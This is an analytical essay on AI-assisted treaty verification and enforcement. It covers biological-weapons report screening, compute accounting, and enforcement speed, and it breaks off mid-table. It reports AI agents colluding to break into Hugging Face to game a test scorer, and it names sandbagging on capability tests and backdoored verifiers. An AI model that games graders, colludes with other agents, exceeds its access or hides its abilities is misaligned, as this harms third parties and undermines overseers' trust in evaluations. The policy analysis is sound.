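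Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* describes how AI could help check the voluntary yearly reports that member states already exchange on their biological activities. The software could translate the reports, find omissions, and compare them with public budgets, purchases, patents and scientific papers. It might detect that a laboratory had started buying equipment for highly infectious pathogens, or that a facility that used to publish regularly had stopped. A human analyst would review each case before any state asked questions.

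In the article's proposal, the system would produce leads rather than verdicts. A state would receive the reasoning behind a concern and time to reply in writing, and could then use the convention's existing consultation procedure. Even this modest system would have very uneven information. Of the 113 states that submitted reports, 74 restricted access to them, so software that read only public reports would cover just 39 states. It would probably raise most of its questions about states that publish a lot.

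More kinds of data might help. In July 2025 the International Science Council's *Strengthening Compliance and Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* proposed monitoring many signs of weaponisation in medical, environmental, intelligence and other data, because scientists might turn a seemingly harmless organism into a deadly one that is on no watchlist. Monitoring more signs could expose more weapons programmes, but it could also cast suspicion on more honest laboratories.

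The public heard little more from Washington until 15 December 2025, when the US delegation held a lunchtime event in Geneva. The flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), which the UN disarmament office (UNODA) hosts, lists "What exactly is AI?" as the first discussion question. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary for arms control, suggested that AI could help states with their yearly reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. The Trench reports that he mentioned verification only in the last paragraph of his remarks and did not connect it with AI. The speakers also avoided a question about how to maintain confidence in AI-assisted verification.

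The convention's annual meeting was due to start that day, but it closed the same afternoon without discussing anything of substance, because Russia objected to the procedure (CBW Events, *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations*, 2025).

By February 2026, delegates to the talks on strengthening the convention broadly agreed that the 2027 review conference should set up a working group on compliance and verification, but disagreed about its scope and about binding measures. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a day-by-day account of the August session, reports that by the end delegates had agreed at least informally on 93.5% of the draft report, and that the United States had raised questions about the words "legally-binding". It does not mention the American AI system. The last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026 and, if it succeeds,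 will produce only a recommendation to keep discussing verification.

It is also unclear who in Washington would develop the idea. UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons* (2026), which relays a Washington Post article, says the White House had about 30 biosecurity specialists at the end of the Biden presidency. It now relies on a small group that includes a junior research fellow without access to classified information and a part-time employee of the research organisation RAND.

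### A hundred false alarms

Suppose that states overcome all this and build a detector that raises an alarm at 99% of violators and only 1% of innocent sites. They use it to scan 10,000 laboratories and factories, 5 of which are violating the treaty.

It will flag 4.95 violators on average (0.99 × 5) and about 100 innocent sites (0.01 × 9,995). That makes about 105 alarms, of which about 5 are real. The chance that a flagged site is a violator is

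4.95 / (4.95 + 99.95) ≈ 4.7%,

or roughly one in 21. A government that treated an alarm as proof would make about twenty false accusations for every true one, using a tool that it could honestly describe as 99% accurate. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. Violators are so rare that even a small error rate among innocent sites produces more alarms than the violators do.

The detector is still useful for deciding where to send inspectors. Inspectors who visited 105 sites at random would have about a 5% chance of finding any violators. If they visit the 105 flagged sites instead, and can recognise a violation when they see one, they have about a 95% chance of finding all five (0.99⁵).

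To make an alarm more likely right than wrong, the designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate below about 0.05%, or one innocent site in 2,000. They could also run a second detector on the flagged sites. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, it would flag about five violators and one innocent site. But a vaccine plant with large fermenters, heavy security and few publications might set off both detectors for the same reasons.

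The 99% figure would be difficult to establish. Historians know of only a handful of secret state biological weapons programmes, such as the Soviet Union's, which is too few to train or test a detector on. Developers would have to invent mock violations, and they would need about 300 trials without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the detector catches at least 99% of them. The result would still apply only to the kinds of violation the developers had thought of.

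### If the violator chooses the miss

The example so far assumes that misses are random, so each violator has a 1% chance of escaping a scan. If scans are also independent, a violator that escapes this year will almost certainly trigger an alarm next year. But a state that knows what the detector overlooks can arrange to escape every time.

The inspectors might not notice the difference. If all five violators use a blind spot, the results change as follows:

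| | Random misses | All five use a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Violators flagged | 4.95 | 0 |
| Innocent sites flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Total alarms | 105 | 100 |
| Violators missed | 0.05 | 5 |

Chance alone would change the number of false alarms by about 10 from one scan to the next, so inspectors could learn nothing from a drop from 105 to 100. They would visit the 100 flagged sites, find no violations, and might reasonably conclude that everyone was complying.

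A state might find a detector's blind spots by stealing a copy and testing disguises on it. If states receive the reasons for each alarm, to keep the system fair, they can also gradually work out what sets one off. For biological weapons, the state being monitored also controls much of the data. If the software looks for laboratories that stop publishing, a weapons laboratory can keep publishing harmless papers. Georgetown Security Studies Review warns that states could feed the system false information, and recommends random checks on the system and periodic "red-teaming", in which testers try to fool it.

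The developer of an AI system used to verify a treaty could install a backdoor that makes it miss certain violations, or a misaligned system could deliberately fail to flag violations in pursuit of its own goals. Tests on mock violations might not reveal either problem.

This changes how much the inspectors have to trust a tool that only ranks sites. They can correct its false alarms by visiting the sites, but they don't normally visit the other 9,895, so in practice the software has cleared those sites without anyone checking.

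Physical evidence makes an AI system's blind spots harder to exploit. If a state hides a silo field from the image software, an analyst who looks at the picture will still see it. Comparing independent sources also helps, since a laboratory that can disguise its purchases may not be able to stop an employee from talking.

Inspectors can also visit some unflagged sites at random, using a draw that the detector does not influence. If they visit 500 a year, a violator hidden in the detector's blind spot has about a 5% chance of being visited in a given year and about a 40% chance over ten years. Those chances are much lower than 99%, but the violator cannot reduce them by studying the software. This works only where a treaty gives inspectors the right to visit, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no routine inspections.

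## Could a treaty that limits AI be verified without trusting AI?

Inspectors would find forbidden AI training easier to detect than a fermenter used to make biological weapons. Developers train the most advanced models on thousands of specialised chips over several months, in large buildings with conspicuous power supplies. Most designs for an AI treaty therefore start by limiting compute. Human inspectors could do most of the checking with physical measurements and cryptography. It is harder to avoid relying on AI's judgement if the treaty also limits research or what models can do.

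*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, goes into the most detail about how to check compliance. In MIRI's draft agreement, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that a coalition led by the United States and China cap the number of operations in a training run, track AI chips and restrict dangerous research. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and acknowledge that some mechanisms are more mature than others (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026).

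Under the RAND scheme, operators declare which AI chips they own and what they used them for. Inspectors then have to confirm four things:

- The declared work really took place as declared.
- The declared work complies with the rules.
- The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
- Nobody has a large hidden stock of chips.

If all four are true, there has been no large-scale violation. A violator needs to defeat only one check and will choose the weakest, so the chance of catching it is roughly the chance that the weakest check works. If one check relies on an unreliable AI's assessment, verification is unreliable even if the other three rely on physics.

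The main mechanisms rest on different things:

| Mechanism | What inspectors learn | What the answer rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Where the chips are and who owns them | People and records |
| On-site inspection | Whether a building and its equipment match the declaration | People |
| Power monitoring | Roughly how much computing took place | Physics |
| Network monitoring | What data passed between the chips | Physics, and software that nobody has written yet |
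| Signed records from the chips | Which code and data the chips used | Cryptography and secure hardware |
| Re-running samples | Whether the declared work gives the declared result | Arithmetic on chips that the inspectors trust |
| Interviews and whistleblowing | What the staff know | People |
| Tests of models and reviews of research | Whether the work is permitted | Judgement, by people or AI |

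### Finding the chips

A chip registry would record each AI chip's location and owner from manufacture to destruction. Inspectors would check the records by visiting a random sample of chips, with help from cameras and hard-to-fake identification marks. Chips sold before the registry began would be harder to register. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023 alone.

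A registry also doesn't show who is using a chip, because customers can rent it from another country. In November 2026 the US government tightened its export rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. An accurate registry of those chips might not list the Chinese companies using them.

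Inspectors therefore need to go to the data centres as well. They could check the plans and visit during construction to make sure there are no hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. Satellite images may help find undeclared sites, but a state could put a data centre underwater, disguise it as an ordinary factory, or spread the work over many small sites. The registry and whistleblowers would still be useful in those cases, so the RAND paper treats satellites and searches for hidden sites as supplements.

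### Accounting for the chips' time

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can ask whether the declared work explains how busy the chips have been. Suppose a developer declares that it trained a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight per token, so the run needed

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

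Suppose the developer used 2,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that the chips achieved 40% of that speed in practice. The chips would have needed about 91 days. If the data centre's electricity records show that they were busy for 120 days, the developer has to account for the other 29. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a failed run that the developer had to restart, but the developer should have declared that too.

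This is also enough to verify a simple compute limit. If a treaty caps the number of operations in a training run, inspectors who have confirmed the size of the model and the amount of data only have to compare the run's total with the cap to decide whether it was legal.

Power sensors can reveal undeclared work if the declared work runs slower than it should, the chips draw more power than it needs, or the pattern of power use doesn't match it. But inspectors' estimates have a margin of error. If they can account for the computing in a data centre of 100,000 chips only to within 5%, up to 5,000 chips' worth of work could go undetected, which is more than the developer in the example used. More sensors would narrow the margin, but fitting one to every chip would mean making and installing millions of devices.

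Devices on the network cables could record a random sample of the data passing between servers, and inspectors could compare it with what the declared work would produce. Nobody has yet worked out how to confirm from such records that a group of chips ran only the declared work. Manufacturers would also have to redesign some of the hardware around the chips before inspectors could see all the traffic between individual chips.

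The chips themselves could give the clearest view of what they run. Secure boot allows a chip to run only approved system software, which could sign a record of all the code and data the chip uses. However, the host state would physically control the chips, and hardware security has a poor history. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security chip that had a high security certification. If the existing chips had a flaw that software couldn't fix, replacing 4 million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

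Governments could use any of these methods without trusting an AI system, but they would have to trust hardware and software that may come from a rival, and defend both against hackers who may have AI help. AI could also help the defenders, sometimes without their needing to trust it. Formal verification, for example, uses a mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification. Writing such proofs takes a lot of skilled labour, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that AI could reduce the cost. A small, well-understood program can check the finished proof, so it doesn't matter much whether the AI that wrote it was honest. People would still have to check that the specification means what they think it means.

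Most of this equipment does not exist in a form states could rely on. According to the RAND paper, most of the technical problems were receiving little or no work in early 2025, and states will probably be able to get around the technical methods until research makes substantial progress.

### Three hundred checks

The main way to confirm that declared work took place is to re-run samples of it. During training, a developer saves copies of the model's weights at intervals. Inspectors choose an interval, load the copy saved at its start onto chips they trust, repeat the declared training steps and check whether the result matches the copy saved at its end. They have to allow for small differences, because calculations on different chips don't always give identical results. They also need tests to catch fake runs that a developer has designed to pass this check.

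The developer won't want inspectors to leave with its model. The two sides could put the trusted chips in a secure room. The inspectors would supply and operate the computers, and the host would control what left the building, perhaps allowing out only a pass or a fail for each sample.

If 1% of a data centre's work is forbidden, each random check has a 99% chance of landing on permitted work. The chance that 300 checks all miss the forbidden work is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding some of it.

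The number of checks inspectors need depends on the share of work that is forbidden, and hardly at all on whether the data centre did a hundred thousand pieces of work or a billion. If the share is 0.1%, they need about 3,000 checks for the same confidence. A violation of fixed size therefore gets harder to find as data centres grow. A secret project that uses 1,000 chips takes up 1% of a data centre with 100,000 chips, but only 0.1% of one with a million.

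The 95% figure assumes that the samples are truly random. Inspectors have to draw them from everything the chips did, because a cheating operator would leave forbidden work off its own list. Power and network monitoring would help show that the list was complete. The operator would also have to hand over a sealed record before the draw, or it could alter the chosen samples afterwards. Each side could contribute part of the random number that decides the draw, so neither could control the result.

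The calculation also assumes that every check is sound, meaning that it recognises forbidden work whenever it lands on some. If it recognises only some of the forbidden work, the results are worse:

| Chance that a check recognises forbidden work | Chance that 300 checks find some | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 299 |
| 50% | 78% | 598 |
| 10% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0% | 0% | No number is enough |

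Re-running training can be a nearly sound check on whether a developer lied about what it did, but it can't detect a violation in work the developer has described accurately. If a treaty bans training on certain biological sequences, and a developer includes them in its declared data in the hope that nobody will notice, the training will still re-run perfectly. Somebody or something has to read the data and recognise the sequences.

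People could do a fair amount of this reading. If an expert needs a day to examine each sample, 300 samples would take one person about 1.3 working years, and 3,000 would take about 13. A government serious about a treaty could pay for that at each of its rival's largest data centres. The bigger obstacle is that the experts would be reading some of the rival's most valuable secrets.

### People who talk

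Interviews and whistleblower programmes could support all four of the RAND paper's checks. A whistleblower programme would give staff regular private contact with inspectors, and perhaps rewards for reporting a violation. Interviews can also expose violations that staff are trying to hide, because those who lie have to keep their stories consistent with each other. National intelligence agencies would also look for leaks. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from them.

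These methods work best when a violation needs many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. If 300 people know about a violation and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 95%. If only 20 people know, it falls to 18%. These figures are optimistic because real employees don't decide independently, and the same threat can silence all of them.

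*Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that interviews and whistleblowing would be weaker at a company that automates most of its research, because it would need fewer people. The paper suggests that a treaty could require developers to train the AI systems that do their engineering to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A developer might remove that training, but the people who removed it could become whistleblowers. Under such a requirement, whistleblowing would depend partly on the honesty of AI systems instead of entirely on people, at the stage of AI development when a treaty might matter most.

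### Where somebody has to judge

For checks that a fixed calculation can't settle, the RAND paper compares three kinds of auditor. Fixed tests are programs whose designers decide everything in advance, so they are predictable but can miss anything the designers didn't foresee. Human auditors can follow up a suspicious result, but they may remember secrets. One proposed remedy is to physically isolate volunteers while they work. AI auditors could also follow up suspicious results, and the two sides could wipe the AI's memory afterwards. According to the paper, it is unclear when AI will be capable and reliable enough for this.

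Secrecy is therefore a large part of the case for AI auditors, and it would still be a reason to use them if a treaty slowed AI development to a pace people could follow. Scher and Thiergart proposed the jointly built "evaluations bot" for much the same reason.

The paper cautiously assumes that its technical mechanisms may have to work without human or AI auditors. This is good evidence that a treaty on compute would not, in principle, need AI judgement. It is weaker evidence that such a treaty would work, because several of the fixed tests are still unsolved problems.

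Some checks of code and logs don't require AI. An ordinary program can count operations, search for known banned data and compare versions of a file, but it will have trouble recognising a banned training method that a developer has rewritten and renamed. Human programmers could recognise it in a small project, but the code for training and running a large model, and the logs it produces, can be too long for a team to read in full. An AI system could select passages for people to read, but nobody would check the ones it missed, as with the laboratories that a detector doesn't flag.

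Separating permitted from forbidden research is harder still. Suppose a team discovers how to train a model with half the usual compute. The discovery makes permitted models cheaper to train, but it also lets a cheat build a forbidden model with half as many chips. The experiment is the same whichever use the team had in mind, and it might need only a few dozen chips, far below the scale that the RAND paper's methods are meant to cover. Inspectors would have to read the team's notes and question its members to decide what the work was for. Honest experts could disagree about this, and an AI system would have no correct answer to learn from.

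Judging what a model can do requires a different kind of trust, because the result depends partly on the honesty of the model under test, even if people write all the questions and mark all the answers. Inspectors can give a model a fixed list of questions about making pathogens and have a simple program score the answers. A high score would be alarming, but a low score may mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that it is holding back. Its developer could have trained it to hold back, or it could be misaligned and do so for its own reasons.

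The practical side of such tests is further along. The UK's AI Security Institute has used security features built into chips to try out confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that works on privacy technology. Such a test can protect the model and the questions from theft, but it can't show that the questions were the right ones, and the RAND paper describes existing tests of AI risks as limited.

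### Can a treaty stick to counting?

War on the Rocks calls the monitoring of training compute the most straightforward of the verifiable limits on advanced AI. Comparing the kinds of rule that a treaty might contain supports this:

| Rule | What inspectors have to establish | Need for judgement |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above a set number of operations | The size of the run | Low |
| No new training, but existing models may run | Whether the chips were training a model or running one | Low to moderate |
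| No model with a certain dangerous ability | What the model can do | High |
| No research that makes dangerous models easier to build | What the research is for and where it could lead | Very high |

A weakness of counting is that developers keep finding ways to do more with less compute. Suppose these improvements halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, and a treaty sets its limit at a hundredth of the amount that would be dangerous today. In less than seven years, a developer could build the dangerous model without breaking the limit, because seven halvings reduce the compute needed by a factor of 128.

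The margin of error in power monitoring would be a problem for the same reason. An unexplained 5% of a data centre's work may be harmless when a dangerous model needs all of the centre's chips for months, but not when 5% of those chips would be enough.

The parties could keep lowering the limit. Inspectors would still only need to count, but they would have to check smaller and smaller sites, and eventually perhaps personal computers. The parties could also limit how many chips the factories make, which is easier to check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions limits on chip manufacturing as a costly way to gain time, along with possible limits on algorithmic experiments that use a lot of compute. Inspectors could find those experiments by the usual accounting, but they would miss experiments that use little compute.

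According to the paper, a limit on compute is unlikely to prevent violations indefinitely. It suggests using verification to monitor the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. A compute limit that lasts only a few years may be enough for that purpose, but it is a serious problem for a plan that relies on the limit until somebody solves alignment, because nobody knows how long that will take.

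Scher, Abecassis and colleagues deal with the problem by restricting dangerous research as well as the scale of training, but limits on research require the judgement that a compute limit avoids. How soon a treaty would need those limits is uncertain. A strict cap on compute might slow the discovery of better methods, since researchers often need large experiments to test whether an idea works at full scale. A complete halt might slow it further.

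Some current proposals go beyond counting. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2 December 2026), VandeHei and Allen reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all called for strict limits on the same day. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to help develop the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan regulatory capture, meaning that companies would shape the rules for their own benefit.

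A limit on compute would not replace Amodei's pause, because the new model could use the same chips and the same number of operations whether it was helping a customer or helping its developer build a successor. Re-running a sample would confirm that the model wrote a certain piece of code, but an inspector would still have to decide whether that code contributed to the next model. The evaluators that Amodei's plan places inside the companies might be able to tell by knowing the projects and talking to the staff. They would have more trouble in a company where AI agents did most of the work and left millions of lines of logs.

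Negotiators could limit only what they can count. Nuclear negotiators did something similar in 1963, when they failed to agree on a comprehensive test ban. As War on the Rocks recounts, the treaty signed instead left out underground tests, which required intrusive verification. The nuclear powers went on testing underground for decades. An AI treaty that left out research would be much easier to verify without AI, but laboratories could legally go on finding ways to make its compute limit obsolete.

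### What have governments agreed?

No government has yet agreed to any of these verification methods in a treaty on advanced AI. China announced talks on AI as a result of the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, but the US at first issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026). In July, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Amodo argues in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026) that such tools would let the two countries slow down together without naively trusting each other.

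The two governments announced more modest steps after Xi's visit to Washington in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both sides' statements. The governments set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due in November, and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The quoted statements contain no limits on AI and no means of verification.

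An incident channel depends on what each side decides to report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology policy specialist Paul Triolo said both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which incidents to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

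On 10 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). A week later, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that neither country had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

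Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet, reports in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi called for more communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance, a news aggregator, reports in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but the Global Times account doesn't mention this. Neither account describes a verification measure or a separate session of the AI dialogue, so the meeting seems to have produced statements of intent at most. The two presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

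Other governments have been more willing to mention verification. On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). By the next day, leaders from 21 countries and the European Commission had backed it, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

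The statement asks companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. It also urges UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification", and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the statement.

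The call is not binding, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that neither the United States nor China signed it. The call also leaves the thresholds for later negotiation. Because these thresholds would concern capability, the proposed institution would have to judge what a model can do, not just add up the operations used to train it. The signatories say that capable AI systems have recently circumvented testing safeguards.

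## Does enforcement at machine speed require AI judgement?

Some enforcement at machine speed, meaning too fast for a person to judge each case before the harm occurs, may need only a simple automatic cutoff. The case for handing enforcement to AI rests mostly on speed. If AI systems can do serious damage in an afternoon, a committee that meets next month won't stop them. But a mechanism can act quickly without judging anything, as a fuse does when it cuts off a faulty circuit.

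Enforcement has five steps: detecting a breach, attributing it to someone, deciding what to do, acting, and hearing appeals. The durations below are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Step | People | Machines | What the machine needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Hours to months | Seconds to minutes | A sensor that records the breach |
| Attributing | Days to years | Seconds, or never | Activity that carries a reliable identity, such as a signed record from a chip |
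| Deciding | Minutes for an engineer on call, months for a regulator | Under a second | A rule that people wrote in advance, or an AI that they trust to judge |
| Acting | Minutes to days | Seconds | A switch that it can operate |
| Hearing appeals | Weeks to years | Seconds | A second opinion that doesn't repeat the first mistake |

The steps don't have to happen in this order. A bank can freeze a stolen card without knowing who stole it.

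### Nine days in July

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Nobody had told them to do this. OpenAI had given them cybersecurity tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake, and intended each agent to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

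The dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| July 2026 | Event | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | The agents first extract confidential data from Hugging Face | 0 |
| 13 | The attack ends | 2 |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the breach without knowing who was responsible | 5 |
| 19 | OpenAI investigates an alarm about its own systems and starts stopping the tests | 8 |
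| 20 | OpenAI connects its agents with the breach | 9 |
| 21 | OpenAI announces the connection | 10 |

The agents worked fast, but people could have followed them. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions they took from 9 to 13 July, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts 7,677 of these on 11 July, an average of one every 11 seconds. Sixteen people working eight hours each could have spent a minute on every action that day.

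They would have had to know there was something to look at. According to noze, several layers of Hugging Face's security produced warnings during the attack, but nobody combined them or gave them a high enough priority. OpenAI had a warning two weeks before the attack. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to the same kind of test. The staff on call wrongly advised that there was no need to stop it.

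A later alarm is better evidence that people can be too slow. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the alarm at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and created an administrator account. A fixed rule that paused the test at the first alarm would have prevented both. Whether that would be a good rule depends on how often the tool raises alarms about harmless activity, but pausing a test causes little disruption.

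AI was most useful for working out what had happened. Hugging Face used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and says this took hours instead of days. METR also had to delegate much of its analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. Attribution depended on OpenAI and Hugging Face comparing what they had found. OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords among files its agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after noticing the theft.

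OpenAI uses an automatic review system in its products but did not use it in these tests. When OpenAI later ran the system on some of the agents' records, it found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew that those records contained an attack. Measuring how often the system would stop harmless work would require a test on thousands of ordinary records.

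Attribution can take much longer. The European Commission detected an AI-run attack on its own systems on 22 October 2026 and confirmed it four days later. On 19 November its spokesman still declined to say who was responsible, according to Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026). But the Commission had already taken several applications offline as a precaution, without needing to name anyone first.

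### The pace of the law

The Commission also enforces the EU's AI Act, and since 2 August 2026 it has had new powers over the companies that make general-purpose AI models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* counts these among the most far-reaching powers any government has claimed over the most advanced AI. Through its AI Office, the Commission can demand information, request access to a model for testing, require measures to reduce risk, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. In extreme cases it can restrict a model or have it recalled, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

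The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports. That was 47 days after the Hugging Face attack ended. On 6 November, nearly four months after the attack began, it sent further questions to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. It still had to ask how many incidents had occurred, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

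ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Better monitoring inside the companies might help them keep track of their agents, and it might well use AI.

However, much of the delay comes from the law rather than from how fast anybody can think. The powers didn't exist when the attack took place. Legal experts also dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents, as Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes. The Act is mainly about models that companies put on the market, but the model behind most of the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

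The law is also slow on purpose, because companies need time to answer and change what they do. The European Commission calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice". When it placed ChatGPT under stricter rules for large online services on 31 August, it gave OpenAI until the end of December to comply, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). An AI system could read the companies' answers in minutes, but if a government shortened the deadlines to match, companies would have little chance to defend themselves.

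Speed matters more for containment than for punishment. A fine can deter the next breach even if it comes a year late, but an order to disconnect agents that are attacking somebody has to arrive during the attack.

### Stopping without judging

Stock markets have long separated containment from punishment. American exchanges halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. These two halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of the day. If the index falls 20%, the exchanges close until the next day. They used the 7% halt four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

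A computer can apply the rule just by comparing two numbers, without finding out who is selling or why. Regulators used their judgement years earlier, when they chose the percentages, and they can take as long as they like to investigate any wrongdoing afterwards.

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes for lack of a similar rule. On 1 August 2012 it started using new software that its staff had failed to install on one of its eight servers, and that server sent out a flood of unintended orders. Staff looking for the fault made things worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working.

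A market-wide halt triggered by the index would not have helped Knight, because the index barely moved. Knight had a $2 million position limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but no automatic control enforced it. A program that stopped all orders once the account passed that limit would have prevented most of the loss without having to diagnose the fault.

Fixed rules can also do harm. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused trading when shares fell 5% and closed the market for the day when they fell 7%. The rule closed the market twice in its first week, the second time after less than half an hour of trading. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before a halt could stop them from selling. Regulators suspended the rule the day after the second closure.

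A government could write similar rules for AI. Chips could stop when a training run passes its declared number of operations, or a data centre could cut its outside connections when an agent in a sealed test reaches the internet. These rules suit limits that inspectors can check by counting, but not limits on research.

### Millions of decisions

Content moderation is the largest existing example of software applying rules that need some judgement. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to tell users why they removed or restricted a post, and to file the explanation in a public database. In the database's first 100 days, eight large social media platforms filed about 353 million decisions, or 41 a second. Software made many of these decisions with no human involved.

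By the Commission's count, users challenged about 165 million decisions in roughly the first two years, and the platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. The error rate across all decisions may differ, since people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, though many with a good case never do. The figure also leaves out harmful posts that the software failed to remove, because nobody receives a notice about those.

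The Act doesn't let platforms decide these appeals by automated means alone. People can handle them because there are far fewer appeals than posts. If each appeal took two minutes, about 1,600 full-time staff could have handled all 165 million over two years. Mistakes are also fairly easy to correct, because a platform can restore a removed post.

Robodebt, an Australian welfare scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019, shows that bulk enforcement can go badly wrong even when machines make no difficult judgements. The government spread people's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported when they claimed benefits. It then asked them to explain any difference or repay the money.

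Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. The student truthfully reported no income while on benefits. The yearly total of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight, so the calculation produced A$500 of "unreported" income for every fortnight on benefits. The student then had to find old payslips to disprove the debt.

The computers did this arithmetic correctly, but the scheme was unlawful because an average doesn't show what somebody earned in a particular fortnight. The government wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. An AI system that followed the government's instructions would have sent the same letters.

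Appeals should have exposed the mistake early. In March 2017 a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals ruled that averaging didn't prove a debt. The government didn't challenge the ruling but kept using averaging on other people for more than two and a half years, until it faced a case in the Federal Court. An appeal that corrects one decision but leaves the rule in place is of little use when a computer is about to apply that rule to thousands of other people.

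### How sure does the machine have to be?

How much judgement a stop requires depends largely on what it costs to be wrong. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, F the cost of a false stop and M the cost of a missed breach. Stopping is cheaper on average if (1 − p)F is less than pM, which means that

p > F / (F + M).

Suppose a missed breach would cost $100 million. Stopping a data centre with 100,000 chips costs $200,000 an hour if an hour on each chip is worth $2.

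| Length of stop | Cost of a false stop | Chance of a real breach needed to justify it |
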